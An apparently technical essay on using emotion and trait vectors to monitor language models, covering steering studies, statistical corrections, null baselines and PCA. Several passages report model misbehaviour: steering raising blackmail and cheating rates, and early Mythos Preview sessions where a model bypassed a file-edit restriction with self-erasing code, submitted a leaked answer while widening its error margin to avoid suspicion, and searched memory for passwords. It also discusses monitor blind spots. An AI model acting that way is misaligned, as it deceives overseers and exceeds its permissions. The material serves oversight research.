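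Valence would also mislead a developer tracking how training changes a model. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base version and found that post-training had raised readings such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered ones such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". These changes mostly moved the model toward negative valence. But when a user told the model it was basically perfect, the post-trained version disagreed more bluntly than the base version did. An alarm for falling valence might have flagged training that made the model less susceptible to flattery.

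### Peiris's objection

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different explanation for the reversal. The vectors may represent situations that people usually describe in emotional terms, rather than emotions themselves.

1. The researchers chose the 171 emotion words and built each vector from stories about one of them.
2. In human writing, emotions go with situations. People with few options left tend to be desperate, and people with a clear plan and the right tools tend to be confident.
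3. A difference of means picks up anything that goes with the label, so it can't separate an emotion from the situation that usually accompanies it.
4. Steering along such a vector also shifts the model's representation of the situation. The behaviour can then change even if the emotion plays no part.
5. Emotion readings can't detect anything the model represents at right angles to all 171 vectors.

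A small example shows how steps 3 to 5 fit together. Suppose the "desperate" vector is (1, 0, 0), and the model cheats when its activation moves along a "few options left" direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0). A movement of 2 along that direction raises the desperate reading by 1.6, so desperation seems to predict cheating. Steering by 2 along "desperate" raises the few-options reading by 1.6, so desperation also seems to cause cheating. The activation could move any distance along a third direction, "hiding a known violation" (0, 0, 1), without changing the desperate reading.

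Step 5 is true of any list of directions, since no list can detect a change outside its span. It matters here only if something dangerous lies outside the span of these 171. Peiris suspects that something does, and lists situational variables that might, such as how likely it is that someone is watching and whether an action can be undone.

Some details support the second and third steps. One of the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most strongly in Sonnet 4.5 is "bankrupt", which describes a person's finances, not a feeling. Peiris notes that steering towards "paranoid" and towards "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, although one is an emotion and the other a personality trait. Steering towards either might put the model in a situation that calls for care. The system card reports that in tasks the models preferred, emotion readings correlated with arousal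 (0.35 to 0.43 across models) more consistently than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22).

Other parts of Peiris's case are weaker. In one Mythos Preview session, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris calls this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe are correct. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, the steered model should have sounded desperate, and in the example transcript it didn't. But an internal state could change a decision without changing the tone of the text, and in the blackmail scenario the same vector did make the model's reasoning frantic.

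### The reply from steering, and a test

The best answer to Peiris comes from the steering experiments. The blackmail scenario described the same situation in every run, but steering with the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. The vector affects what the model does, whatever it represents, so it is worth monitoring. In the example cheating task, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering raised the cheating rate from 30% to 100% with no clear change in tone. This is the reverse of what Peiris writes at one point, that desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour.

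The effects were also fairly specific to each emotion. Strong anger led to an impulsive disclosure, less nervousness led to fewer moral doubts, and more "loving" led to flattery. One would predict these effects from the emotional labels. The situational account could probably explain them too, but only by choosing a different situation for each effect after seeing the result. Peiris makes the same objection to the emotional account, since it can assign a new emotion to every kind of misbehaviour.

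Steering can't settle the disagreement, because by step 4 both accounts predict that it will work. Peiris therefore proposes using a second tool on the same episodes. In two coding sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model used self-erasing code to bypass a restriction on editing files. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic analysed both sessions with SAE features and an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the account of these sessions includes no emotion readings.

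The main test is to take those readings. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, emotion vectors miss an important kind of misbehaviour. The first session is especially useful because the verbaliser described growing excitement while the model devised the exploit and purely strategic thinking while the model hid the evidence. If the situational account is right, the emotion readings should be high in the first phase and flat in the second.

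Peiris suggests two further checks. The first is to compute the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The highest similarities, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", were only about 0.13, so a change along that feature would barely affect the emotion readings. The second is to see whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, desperation probably doesn't start the cheating.

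The main test would be more informative about monitoring than about what the vectors represent. Flat readings would show that an emotion monitor has a blind spot, but not that the "desperate" vector represents a situation rather than an emotion. High readings would not refute Peiris, who expects many situations to register on the emotion vectors. Hollowell's later replication doesn't settle what the vectors represent either, because it involved no steering and no misbehaving agent.

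### Whose trait a direction represents

Even an accurate label can be incomplete if it doesn't specify whose emotion the direction represents. Sofroniew and colleagues built a second set of vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The direction for an emotion in the current speaker was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the same emotion in the other speaker. These directions didn't depend on which speaker was the human, and they were much the same when both speakers were people. The story-based vectors were closer to those for the current speaker, so a monitor that used them to track a user's anger while the assistant was speaking might detect very little of it.

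Trait vectors may be less stable when the model takes on a new character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) re-extracted trait vectors while prompting the model to adopt different personas. The direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed between personas, which affected both steering and probes. This is a problem for monitoring because researchers usually extract their vectors from the default assistant, but a monitor is most useful when the model has stopped acting as that assistant.

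The problem affects some directions more than others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a direction on the default assistant's choices between tasks and used it to steer six personas. Steering moved the average chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95%, and the effect was large for every persona. But on open-ended prompts, the same direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A developer who tested it only on choices between tasks might have labelled it "preference" and not noticed that it can also strengthen whichever character the model is playing.

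### Traits that standard extraction misses

A monitor can also lack a direction for a trait because the usual method fails to find one. Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits, scoring from 0 to 100 how strongly a model showed each one before and after steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called a trait intractable if it started low and changed little with steering, or if extraction produced nothing usable.

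| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5, plus "evil" |

Refusals had blocked extraction of the "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers partly recovered it from a public variant that others had finetuned to put finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model's activations, the average evil score rose as high as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so some answers were extremely evil and others hardly at all. When the model still refused, it usually changed course while reasoning, before answering.

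A failed extraction is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the trait. But the borrowed vector needs more testing before anyone uses it in a monitor. Zeng and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same length or vectors from shuffled labels, so it's unclear how much of the effect was specific to this direction. They also tested only whether the vector could make the original model behave badly, not whether a reading along it could predict bad behavior.

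### What would validate a label

A direction should first predict the trait it is labeled with in data unlike the examples that produced it. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect 15 emotions even when a character was hiding them. On new examples of the same kinds, its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, far above the 7% expected by chance. But on ordinary documents, it gave its highest readings to passages with little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training data and didn't treat it as a measure of hidden emotion.

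The direction should also predict better than a simpler measure, because an accurate reading can still add nothing to what the model's output already shows. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. Classifiers that used only the readings along these directions sorted tweets into positive and negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. The researchers then used the readings to correct the models' own judgements of 20,000 Amazon reviews. This improved on the uncorrected models, but did not consistently beat a correction based only on how strongly the model favoured the answer "positive" over "negative".

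The second requirement is that steering be selective. A push along the direction should change the named behaviour more than other behaviours, and more than an equally large push in a random direction would. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing the emotion directions from the activations of two models. On tweets, this lowered the models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Removing the emotion directions therefore had a specific effect on tweets, but perhaps not on film reviews.

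Researchers should steer both ways and at several strengths, because the effect of a direction can change sign. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords it was not supposed to have, while the "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. When Anthropic steered strongly towards the feature, the search became less common because the model recognised the danger and refused. Steering away also made the search less common, because the model no longer thought of it. The label describes the feature's content well enough, but a high reading could come before either a violation or a refusal.

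Lastly, the factor proposed by a rival explanation should not change the reading when the named trait is absent. As with warmth and sycophancy, testing this requires examples with both the trait and the factor, with neither, and with each alone. To test Peiris's objection, researchers could write stories about calm people with few options left and desperate people with many.

| | Few options left | Many options left |
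|---|---|---|
| Desperate character | High on either account | High only if the direction measures the emotion |
| Calm character | High only if the direction measures the situation | Low on either account |

If the reading is moderately high in both mixed cases, the direction partly measures both properties. A developer would also need to repeat these checks after further training, because a label that was accurate for one checkpoint may not be accurate for the next. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual SAE features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training.

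## Chance findings and interchangeable directions

A direction with a well-tested label can still give an unusual reading by chance, and the more directions a monitor tracks, the more likely it is that at least one will. With seven independent probes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With 171 such probes, as many as the emotion vectors extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, each check produces between eight and nine false alarms on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 6,500.

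These calculations should include every reading someone looked at. Seven traits read at each of 32 layers make 224 readings, even if the researcher publishes only the best layer.

Even when a reading is not due to chance, it may depend on which direction was chosen. Many directions can fit the same label about equally well, and they may give different readings for the same change in the model.

### Correcting for many probes

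A p-value is the chance of a reading at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of readings. For an overall rate of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, with seven readings, and at most about 0.0003 with 171.

Holm's method is never less sensitive than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/7, the second with 2 × 0.05/7, and so on, then counts the largest p-value within its limit and every smaller one as significant. The p-values in this example are invented.

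| Trait | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Honesty | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Confidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Harmlessness | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Helpfulness | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Power-seeking | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Corrigibility | 0.450 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

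Without correction, five traits pass. Four pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, two under Holm (the honesty limit is 0.0083 before rounding), and only sycophancy under Bonferroni. The right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A researcher screening 171 emotions for closer study can accept one false lead in twenty, but a developer who would halt a training run over a single alarm probably can't.

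Correlation between probes makes false alarms harder to recognise, because the probes tend to be wrong together. Suppose a monitor has ten probes with a 5% false alarm rate each, and the noise in any two has a correlation of 0.8. The average number of false alarms is 0.5, the same as if the probes were independent. Compared with independent probes, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 40% to about 17%, but the chance of five or more at once rises from about 1 in 16,000 to 3.6%. An evaluator who saw "afraid", "scared", "frightened", "nervous" and "panicked" all rise might count them as five independent pieces of evidence, when the same noise could have moved them all.

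Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the readings are correlated, though correlation makes them stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee covers independent readings and some kinds of positive correlation. For 171 readings, a version that covers every kind of correlation has limits about 5.7 times stricter.

### Why random directions are a weak comparison

All of these corrections use p-values, and a p-value is only as reliable as its null, the description of how readings are distributed when there is no real effect. A common null uses readings on random unit vectors. If the sycophancy reading moved further than the readings on 1,000 random directions, that seems like strong evidence of a change specific to sycophancy.

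A random direction is often a poor baseline for a trait direction, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a random unit vector captures on average 1/3,584 of the total variance, or about 0.03%. A trait direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the dominant coordinate captures 0.1² × 59%, or about 0.6%, from that coordinate alone. Its readings would typically be more than four times as large as those on a random direction, whatever its label. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) also treats exceeding such a baseline as weak evidence by itself, since any structure can produce that result.

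Drawing random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations makes them favour the same dimensions, but it can overcorrect and make the test too strict. In Qwen, the matched directions nearly all lined up with the dominant coordinate, and the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between pairs of them was 0.995, so no trait direction could stand out. To address this, Reblitz-Richardson divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing both the trait directions and the null.

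A null result also needs a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. At one token position in OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson projected known moral directions onto the subspace spanned by other moral directions. The projected directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random benchmark of 0.56. Because the test missed these known positives, it cannot show that anything else is absent.

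### Shuffled labels and other nulls

In a label-shuffling test, the researcher randomly reassigns which response in each pair is labeled sycophantic, then rebuilds the vector in the usual way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that this null shows whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect, while a covariance-matched null shows whether any direction typical of the activations can.

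In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three nulls for a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. They adjusted every push to change the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. The sycophancy vector had an average effect of 4.23 on their scale.

| Null (320 vectors each) | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that beat the real one | Share with cosine to the real one of at least 0.5 |
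|---|---|---|---|
| Random unit vectors | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector passed against the first two nulls but failed against shuffled labels, where its corrected p-value was 0.016 and the preset threshold was 0.01. A researcher who tested it only against random unit vectors would have reported a clear success.

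The failure is less serious than it looks, because many of the shuffled vectors were still partly sycophancy vectors. All four that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.80 to it. Suppose every sycophantic response differs from its honest partner by exactly the same vector. Swapping some of the labels flips some of the signs, but the average is still a multiple of that vector, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the original direction or its opposite. Adding more pairs doesn't change this. The length before rescaling is more informative, because with 100 identical differences the shuffled average is typically only a tenth as long as the real one.

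Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely the shuffled vectors align with the real one. To check that a vector could pass, they also tested one for continuing English text in French, and it beat similar versions of all three nulls in two models.

Two other comparisons are often more relevant to a developer monitoring drift. The first uses vectors for unrelated concepts, such as formality or verbosity, which come from the same extraction method and represent something real. If they move as much as the sycophancy vector, the training has probably changed the model's style or just moved it a long way. The second uses matched benign training, like the safe extreme-sports stories described earlier, which differs from the training being tested only in whether the answers are sycophantic. This null takes the most work, but it comes closest to isolating the effect of the training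 data's content.

### Probes that learn the labels themselves

A probe can also succeed by memorising its examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this using grammatical labels such as noun and verb. Their control task gave each word one random label everywhere it appeared, so "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

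On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network's score on the random labels showed how much it could memorise.

A version for sycophancy would give each extraction question a random label shared by all its responses. If a probe predicts those labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on sycophancy may come from identifying the questions. The control has to match the shortcut researchers suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone partly predicted success.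 On average, probes trained on the real labels still had an AUROC 0.28 higher than the control's in Llama and 0.26 higher in Qwen.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions the assumption that high accuracy on random control labels reflects only the probe. Activations encode which word is present, and a good method of reading them may pick that up. Low selectivity is a reason for further checks, but it doesn't prove that the real property is missing.

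### Removing one direction and finding another

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) showed that many directions can predict the same property. They trained a linear classifier to separate words with male associations from words with female ones, using word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words). They then removed the direction the classifier had used and trained a new one, as Ying and colleagues later did with truth directions. Over 35 rounds, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions carry information about gender. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still tell the two groups of words apart with 85% accuracy.

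In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the difference between the class means with one projection and got the same result as the earlier method did with 10 to 15. The embeddings therefore need not contain dozens of separate representations of gender.

The earlier example of filters and patterns explains the discrepancy. The two groups differed by (3, 0) on average, but the best classifier used the direction (1, 2). Removing (1, 2) leaves an average difference of (2.4, −1.2), so another classifier can still separate the groups, whereas removing (1, 0) leaves no difference in the averages. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on which direction the researcher removes each time. Showing that representations behave differently is better evidence that they are separate, as when some truth directions work on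 every kind of statement and others on only one.

### Whether steering can identify a direction

A direction is identifiable if the evidence fits only that direction, ignoring its length. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments cannot identify one. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is approximately

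change in output = J × steering vector

where J is a matrix of the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector n has no effect, so that J × n = 0, then adding any amount of n to a steering vector leaves the output the same.

Suppose the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates. Steering along (1, 0, 0) and along (1, 0, 5) then has the same effect, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of just 0.20. Used as monitors, they can give very different readings, and successful steering can't show which reading is right. If the activation moves by 2 along the third coordinate, the first direction reads 0 and the second, scaled to length 1, reads 1.96.

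The algebra is sound, but the experiments are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Llama model and a Qwen model on five traits, with and without an added random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the resulting text about the same, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But the added vector did change the models' predictions, and in Qwen it shifted the next-token scores about as much as the original steering had. The classifiers evidently did not detect most of that change. In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is hard to call equivalent.

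They also compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the differences in effect were at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors would look equally effective if neither did much, so this comparison is persuasive only if the steering effects are strong.

### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, May 2026) provides a more practical example. It compares a targeted sycophancy vector, built from about 2,000 pairs of answers, with vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge). The role vectors came from the library that Lu and colleagues had released with the Assistant Axis, and were made without sycophancy labels. The test had 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers.

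Every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 to the targeted vector. Yet on average, the vectors for the three roles changed how strongly the model favoured the user's answer by 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

| Steering | Gemma: change in preference | Gemma: change in sycophantic answers | Qwen: change in preference | Qwen: change in sycophantic answers |
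|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted vector | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

The random row uses the same strength and sign as the roles. The result is stronger in Gemma, where all three roles were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average and reduced sycophantic answers about as much as the targeted vector did. In Qwen, random vectors varied so much that the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The targeted vector was only about one standard deviation beyond the average of random vectors at its own setting. The 98% figure therefore compares two effects that may both be partly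 due to general disturbance. It also falls to about 62% when the measure is the share of sycophantic answers.

Kelkar and colleagues found that a role's name did not reliably predict how steering would affect sycophancy. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not consistently increase it. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced it in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from those roles reduced it. Steering along the Assistant Axis reduced the model's preference for the user's answer by 2.41 in Qwen, more than the targeted vector did, but by only 0.38 in Gemma.

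As with refusal, a monitor that measured only the targeted direction could easily miss a change of this kind, because a push along one of the role vectors would move the targeted reading by less than 17% of the push's length. Kelkar and colleagues rightly say that near-orthogonality at one layer doesn't show that the vectors work through different mechanisms.

### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

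Some labels fit a single direction much better than others. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which appeared as a preprint in February 2026, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs in the examples used to build a vector. Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality.

Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs agreed, as measured by the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average but a cosine similarity of only 0.45. Agreement also makes shuffled vectors resemble the original, so the trait vectors whose pairs agree most can be the hardest to distinguish from shuffled ones.

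The other sign was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the vector, measured by

d′ = (difference between the two means) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

Steering was more reliable when d′ was larger. Braun suggests that steering fails when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also built seven versions of each vector, one per prompt type. The prompt types differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The versions pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. A low cosine similarity between two teams' sycophancy vectors therefore doesn't prove that either team made a mistake.

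### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in a standard way. Some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models needs similar statistical scrutiny, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, state its uncertainty, and compare it against explicit alternatives.

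Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. Probes trained on its activations still classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. They then compared probes on the real BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised copies. Random layers can pass on information that is already in the words, so a probe's success doesn't show that training taught the model to compute sentiment. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to detect negative reviews, but it does matter for a claim about the model's disposition.

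They calculate the p-value as

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of null results)

With 20 null results the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing seven traits with Bonferroni needs at least 139.

Correction and better nulls do not solve the identifiability problem, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper one. They give the example of a network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either component leaves the output correct, so the other looks like the full explanation. More data of the same kind would never settle the matter, but setting each component to 1 in turn when the input is 0 would, because the output changes both times. Until someone runs that experiment, Méloux and colleagues say, researchers should report every explanation that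 fits.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in interpretability methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical remedies. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will remove these errors without any statistical reform. They exempt exploratory work, which seems right. A researcher may look through 171 emotions for ideas, as long as they test the best idea on new data.

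### Testing a claim that sycophancy rose

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on customer service conversations and wants to know whether it has become more sycophantic. Before looking at any readings, the developer should write down the trait, the expected direction of change, the layer, the test prompts and the extraction method. The claim needs no correction for multiple tests if sycophancy was the only trait in the plan, but if the monitor has seven traits and the developer noticed sycophancy because its reading moved most, the claim needs a correction for seven tests.

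The best null here comes from matched benign training. The developer finetunes ten more copies for the same number of steps, with different random seeds, on similar conversations in which the assistant politely corrects mistaken customers. Suppose the sycophancy reading rises by an average of 0.4 in these copies, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and by 1.3 in the model under test. If the developer compared the 1.3 with zero instead, they would wrongly attribute 0.4 of the rise to sycophantic content.

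Ten copies are too few for the counting formula, which cannot give a p-value below 1/11. If the readings vary roughly normally between copies, the developer can use a t-test:

t = (1.3 − 0.4) / (0.2 × √(1 + 1/10)) = 4.3

With nine degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.002. Multiplying by seven for the seven traits gives 0.014, which is significant at the 5% level. If the developer also tried four layers and kept the best, the multiplier is 28 and the result is 0.056, just above the threshold. The developer should also check whether vectors for formality and verbosity rose by as many standard deviations.

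Next, the developer extracts the sycophancy vector again from the original model, using new questions and prompts from a different helper model. This step can change the result, since rewording alone made Nghiem and colleagues' monitor miss more of the dangerous checkpoints. The new vector may point in a slightly different direction, but it should show a similar rise relative to the benign copies. A third vector, extracted from the finetuned model, would help check whether training has changed how the model represents the trait. If only the original vector shows the rise, the finding may depend on a quirk of the examples used to extract it.

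The last step is to test behaviour on questions that were not used in the extraction. Some users should state false beliefs and others true ones, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The test should include free-form answers as well as multiple choice, with the options in both orders. Kelkar and colleagues had to balance the order because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A. Whoever grades the answers should not know which model wrote them.

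If the finetuned model gives in to mistaken users more often than the benign copies do, the developer has good evidence that sycophancy rose. The developer can then steer the model back along the vector, with equally disruptive random pushes as a control, to test whether the internal change helps cause the behaviour. If the readings rose but the answers did not change, the developer should claim only that the activations moved along a direction extracted for sycophancy, and test more situations before calling it a change in disposition.

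## Reducing many directions to a few

Each reading added to a monitor makes the correction for chance findings stricter, and many of the added readings largely repeat one another. Instead of monitoring one axis or hundreds of labels, a developer can combine the trait directions into two or three components and monitor those. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), but its components depend heavily on the vectors that go into it.

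### PCA on traits, activations and drift

PCA on trait vectors finds the main way the listed traits differ. PCA on activations finds the main way a model's internal state varies between texts. PCA on drift finds the main change that a set of training runs has in common. These three directions can be quite different in the same model.

Separate teams have studied all three in Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 385 traits, each the difference between two opposite poles such as warm and cold. PC1 explained 37% of the variance in these vectors and separated traits like knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. PC2 explained 22% and separated warm, friendly traits from cold, hostile ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that 59% of the variance in the activations themselves lies in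 one coordinate, which has no obvious connection with character. When Nghiem and colleagues finetuned the model, its trait readings moved mainly along a direction close to their pooled axis, towards lower harmlessness and helpfulness.

Lu and colleagues repeated their role analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using responses the assistant version had written, and got nearly identical components. Assistant training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but here it hardly changed how characters differ. A developer who wants to monitor finetuning should therefore be wary of an axis that comes from trait or role vectors.

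### How near-synonyms change PC1

Suppose a list contains three traits: honest, candid and warm. Honest and candid have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and both are orthogonal to warm. If m unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of c with each other and 0 with everything else, the component they share has size

1 + (m − 1) × c

If PCA doesn't subtract the average vector first, a component's share of the variance is its size divided by the number of traits on the list. Honesty's component has size 1.96, so its share is 1.96/3, or 65%. Now the developer adds near-synonyms of "warm", each with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "warm" and to one another.

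| Trait list | Honesty component | Warmth component | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, candid, warm | 65% | 33% | Honesty |
| The same, plus friendly and kind | 39% | 58% | Warmth |
| The same, plus friendly, kind, caring, gentle and affectionate | 25% | 73% | Warmth |

The model is the same in every row, so the rise from 58% to 73% reflects only the developer's choice of words and isn't stronger evidence for a single main axis. PCA on trait readings has the same problem, because one change in warmth moves all the warmth readings together. PCA on drift in the full activation space doesn't use a trait list, but it depends just as much on which training runs the developer includes.

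One remedy is to group the near-synonyms, average each group into one vector of length 1, and run PCA again. In the example this leaves two orthogonal vectors that each account for 50% of the variance, so neither honesty nor warmth is the main axis. Geng and colleagues compared the relations between traits in Qwen with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and found a correlation of 0.77. When they used a similar grouping to leave out pairs of traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable, the correlation was still 0.71. This supports the match with human judgements, but their PCA used all 385 traits, so the 37% may still depend partly on how many words for intellect were on the list.

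Other lists give different first components. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) applied PCA to 17 ways of appraising emotional situations, and the first component tracked pleasantness and enjoyment in both people and language models. In Geng and colleagues' analysis, the most similar component was the second.

### How many components to keep

Geng and colleagues concentrate on two components because the third explains less than 10% of the variance. A steep drop like this is a good reason to draw a two-dimensional map, but the components after the second together explain 41% of the variance, and some of that may matter for monitoring.

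Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each component with what random data of the same size would produce. For 385 random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the largest component would explain only about 0.5% of the variance, so a third component that explained even 1% would pass. The test is lenient here because purely random vectors are a weak comparison, as they are for single trait directions.

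For drift, the usual version shuffles each trait's readings separately among the training runs, which keeps each trait's spread but removes the correlations between traits. Suppose seven standardised readings give components with variances of 4.2, 1.3 and five values below 1. If the 95th percentiles from shuffled data are 1.9 for the largest component and 1.5 for the next, the developer keeps only the first. A common rule of thumb, which keeps every component with a variance above 1, would have kept two. But shuffling also removes correlations caused by overlapping trait directions, so a component can pass just because the directions for honest and candid are similar. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this by projecting random drift onto their actual trait directions.

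Held-out prediction tests whether a component is useful for data not used to build it. The developer builds the components from some training runs, hides one trait reading in each of the other runs, and estimates it from that run's remaining readings. The error usually falls as the developer adds real components, then rises once the extra ones mostly fit noise. Hiding a reading is essential because adding components always improves the reconstruction of readings included in the calculation. Holding out whole datasets is also better than holding out single checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar.

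If the aim is to detect danger, the developer should use the components to predict misaligned behaviour instead of hidden readings. A different number of components may work best for this.

### Rotated factors and their names

Once a developer has chosen two components, any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane describes the data equally well. Factor analysts call switching from one pair to another a rotation. The table shows how strongly four invented traits depend on each of the two components, before and after a 45-degree rotation.

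| | General good character | Kind rather than precise | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, friendly | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Precise, diligent | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Share of variance | 49% | 16% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

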